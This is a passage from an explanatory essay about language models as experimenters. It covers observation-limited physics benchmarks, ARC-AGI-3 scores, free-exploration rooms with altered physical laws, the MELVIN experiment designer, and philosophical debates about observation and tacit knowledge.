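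The timing of observations matters most for measuring a star's greatest speed, because a star on a long, narrow orbit moves fastest only briefly, when it passes close to its companion. The model has to calculate speed from the distance between two observed positions, which gives an average and so underestimates a short peak. A sensible plan is to observe the whole orbit at wide intervals, find the fastest stretch, and then observe that stretch more closely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in one run and came within 2% of the right answer using 40 observations. In another run with 40 observations, it lost track of where the star had been fastest and looked closely at slower parts of the orbit. Its speed estimates rose because the observations were closer together, but it apparently took the rise as a sign that it was approaching the peak, and its final answer was 45% off.

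The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, answered 49% of questions correctly with up to 100 observations and 74% when it received all the positions. The limit hurt more than this difference suggests, because the researchers accepted errors of 5% to 70%, depending on the question, when observations were limited, but at most 5% when the model had all the positions. On average, o4-mini-high used only 33 of its 100 observations, and GPT-4o used 12.

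In some of the simulations, gravity fell as 1/*r*^(2+α), and the model had to find α. If the true value was 0.03, any answer between 0.009 and 0.051 counted as correct. o4-mini-high solved these tasks consistently when it had all the positions, but not when it was limited to 100 observations of its own choosing. That limit was more than enough if the observations were chosen well. An expert needed only 70 to get within 2%, whereas 100 evenly spaced observations led to errors of more than 1,000%.

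All of these models are old by now, and training can reduce the habit of stopping early. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes an agent trained to choose its next line of investigation. In simulated physics tasks, the training cut premature stopping from 27% to 6%, and cut repeated small variations on an unproductive idea from 51% to 23%. In one task, the agent had to decide whether a force depended on *p*₁/*p*₂ or *p*₁/√*p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are properties of the particles. The two formulas agree when *p*₂ is 1, but when it is 4, the first gives a quarter of *p*₁ and the second gives half. The agent varied *p*₂ alone and found that the first was right. The same persistence was a drawback in other tasks, where the agent kept trying to improve a score after settling which law applied.

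### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of simple video games that come without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and how to win by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that humans can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model was the same both times, so the 37-point gap shows how much the score depends on the software around the model. In a long game, that software determines which of its earlier moves and conclusions the model can still see. If the software drops the model's discovery that a certain button rotates a shape,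 the model has to rediscover this.

The 62.7% is the fairer figure for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% is better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can work out under good conditions. Neither figure measures how well another company's model would do with software designed for it. Running several models with each company's software would help to separate the model's contribution from the software's.

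### Noticing that something is odd

Players of these games know there is something to win, but Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, gave models no goal. They put each model in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told it to explore freely for up to 100 turns. The model could push, throw and carry things, and design its own apparatus. In 14 of the 15 rooms, one law of physics differed from the real one. For example, an invisible force drove a red ball north, but paused for a while whenever anyone pushed or threw something.

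An attempt counted as a discovery if the model's report stated the law correctly and the recorded experiments supported everything the report claimed. GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 attempts (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. This exaggerates GPT-6 Astra's lead, because Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 7 attempts, one fewer than GPT-6 Astra, although none of Claude's reports passed the check on evidence. Another OpenAI model judged the reports and may have been biased toward the way GPT-6 Astra presents evidence.

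In the room with the northward force, both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start to move again while they were holding a blue one. GPT-6 Astra dropped its planned tests, timed the delay and found the cause, while Gemini carried on with the tests it had planned. The eighteenth-century scientists who measured heat in the spectrum without measuring beyond the red made a similar mistake, although they had less reason to suspect anything.

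GPT-6 Astra was also good at ruling out other explanations. In another room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colour when they collided. They could have swapped colours, or each could have flipped to the other colour. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, and both stayed red. This fits swapping, whereas flipping would have turned both balls blue.

Being able to build apparatus seemed to help, since GPT-6 Astra made only 2 discoveries in 42 attempts without it, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six. Raising the limit to 500 turns had no effect because the model still stopped after about 40. Telling it to look for an altered law and giving it a clue about where increased its discoveries from 7 to 12.

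The remaining room had ordinary physics, and the judge rejected 13 of 36 reports on it because they claimed the laws were altered or gave explanations without enough evidence. For instance, a DeepSeek model concluded that a grey floor tile was slippery because a ball rolled farther on it after the same push. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its speed could explain the difference. The model should have started each trial with the ball at rest.

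### Experiments designed by a machine

Computers were designing real physics experiments before large language models existed. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* describes MELVIN, a program by the physicist Mario Krenn. He and his colleagues wanted to put three photons, or particles of light, into a particular entangled state, in which measuring one photon determines the results of measuring the others. They tried for months to design a suitable experiment and failed, then MELVIN found one within hours. It combined lasers, crystals and other standard parts at random, calculated what each arrangement would produce, and kept the useful ones as parts for later designs.

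In 2016 MELVIN produced a design that Krenn first took for a bug, because it gave much more entanglement than he thought two crystals could. He eventually realised that it used an idea from the early 1990s. Suppose two crystals each produce 1,000 pairs of photons a second, along paths that overlap so exactly that nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from. Quantum theory adds the contributions of the crystals before squaring them to get a rate, so the detectors can register

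$$(1+1)^2\times1000=4000\quad\text{or}\quad(1-1)^2\times1000=0$$

pairs a second, depending on a small change in the length of a path. Krenn's team extended the idea to more crystals. In 2021 a group led by Lan-Tian Feng in China, working with Krenn, reported that they had built a four-crystal version on a chip and collected data for more than 16 hours.

MELVIN did a calculation that nobody had done, but quantum theory already determined what each arrangement would do. Feng's group, not MELVIN, made the observations. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist not involved in the project, said that as far as he knew no human had thought of the generalised experiment in the intervening decades, and that perhaps none ever would have. But he agreed with another physicist, Eric Cavalcanti, that such programs were still far from having new concepts, and called them tools for now. That seems right for MELVIN,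 which found the arrangement, while Krenn worked out the principle that made it useful for other experiments.

### Observing or reading a dial

Philosophers disagree about whether someone with a thermometer observes infrared light or only the thermometer. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen counted something as observable only if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them from nearby, but a subatomic particle is not, because people see only its effects, such as the trail of droplets it leaves in a cloud chamber. On this view, a scientist can accept the theory of infrared light because it fits everything observable, without having to believe that the rays exist.

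Ian Hacking objected in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that scientists have good reason to trust what they see through a microscope. Small dark bodies in blood cells show up under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, which work by different physical processes, and Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false spots. Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), saw no good reason to let human senses set the limits of observation. Instruments can strengthen a sense, as telescopes do, or detect properties that humans cannot sense. Van Fraassen later compared microscope images to rainbows, which everyone can see and photograph although there is no coloured arch in the sky.

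Van Fraassen's distinction is hard to apply to a language model, which has no senses of its own. If only the model's own senses count, it observes nothing, and a thermometer reading is just more text for it to explain. If human senses count too, it can observe whatever people can. Humphreys's view is simpler to apply, since a sensor connected to a model can extend what the system detects, as it can for a person.

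No experiment will settle this dispute, but Hacking's argument is useful in practice. Two readings that agree are good evidence only if their errors are independent, as in the earlier example of the coin sensors. Instruments that work by different processes seldom share a fault. A model could check the remote control by having someone test it with a card that glows in infrared light, because the card does not depend on the camera's chip.

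### What scientists don't write down

Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that instruments can't give models access to the conversations in which small groups of experts first form new scientific knowledge. In their view, much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it into words, while models learn mainly from what people write down, often after those conversations. Harry Collins is a sociologist who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and Simon Thorne is a computer scientist.

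Their main example is a survey that Collins published in 2014. He sent several physicists a paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The paper was well written, its author was a physics professor, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists chose not to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the journal and the paper drew on the same few people, and the argument resembled other attacks on relativity.

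A model could check some of this without hearing any conversations. It could look up the author's record, see who cites the journal, and compare the argument with older attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne rightly reply that it would be hard to say how much self-citation is too much, but physicists have to make the same judgement. A laboratory can also give a model spoken knowledge by sharing recordings of its meetings.

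Practical skill is a harder case, because people often can't describe it even when asked. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. A model that operates a real instrument may face the same difficulty, but most of the simulated worlds remove it by returning a clean number for every measurement.

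Collins and Thorne think the problem affects some sciences more than others. They expect machines to make useful contributions in fields where researchers agree on methods and assumptions. Their example is molecular biology, also the field of Claude's disputed enzyme discovery.

Collins and Thorne's explanation of how models improve is less convincing. In the Monty Hall problem, a player picks one of three doors, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player does better to switch to the third. ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version in 2023, but models solved it a year or so later. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new writing about that version, or to corrections by the developers, and reject the idea that the models had become better at reasoning. They then invented their own version, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted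 that models would soon catch up for the same reasons. But models would also catch up if their reasoning improved, so that result would fit both explanations. A fairer test would give each new model a version that nobody has discussed. If newer models still did better, writing about that version could not be the reason.
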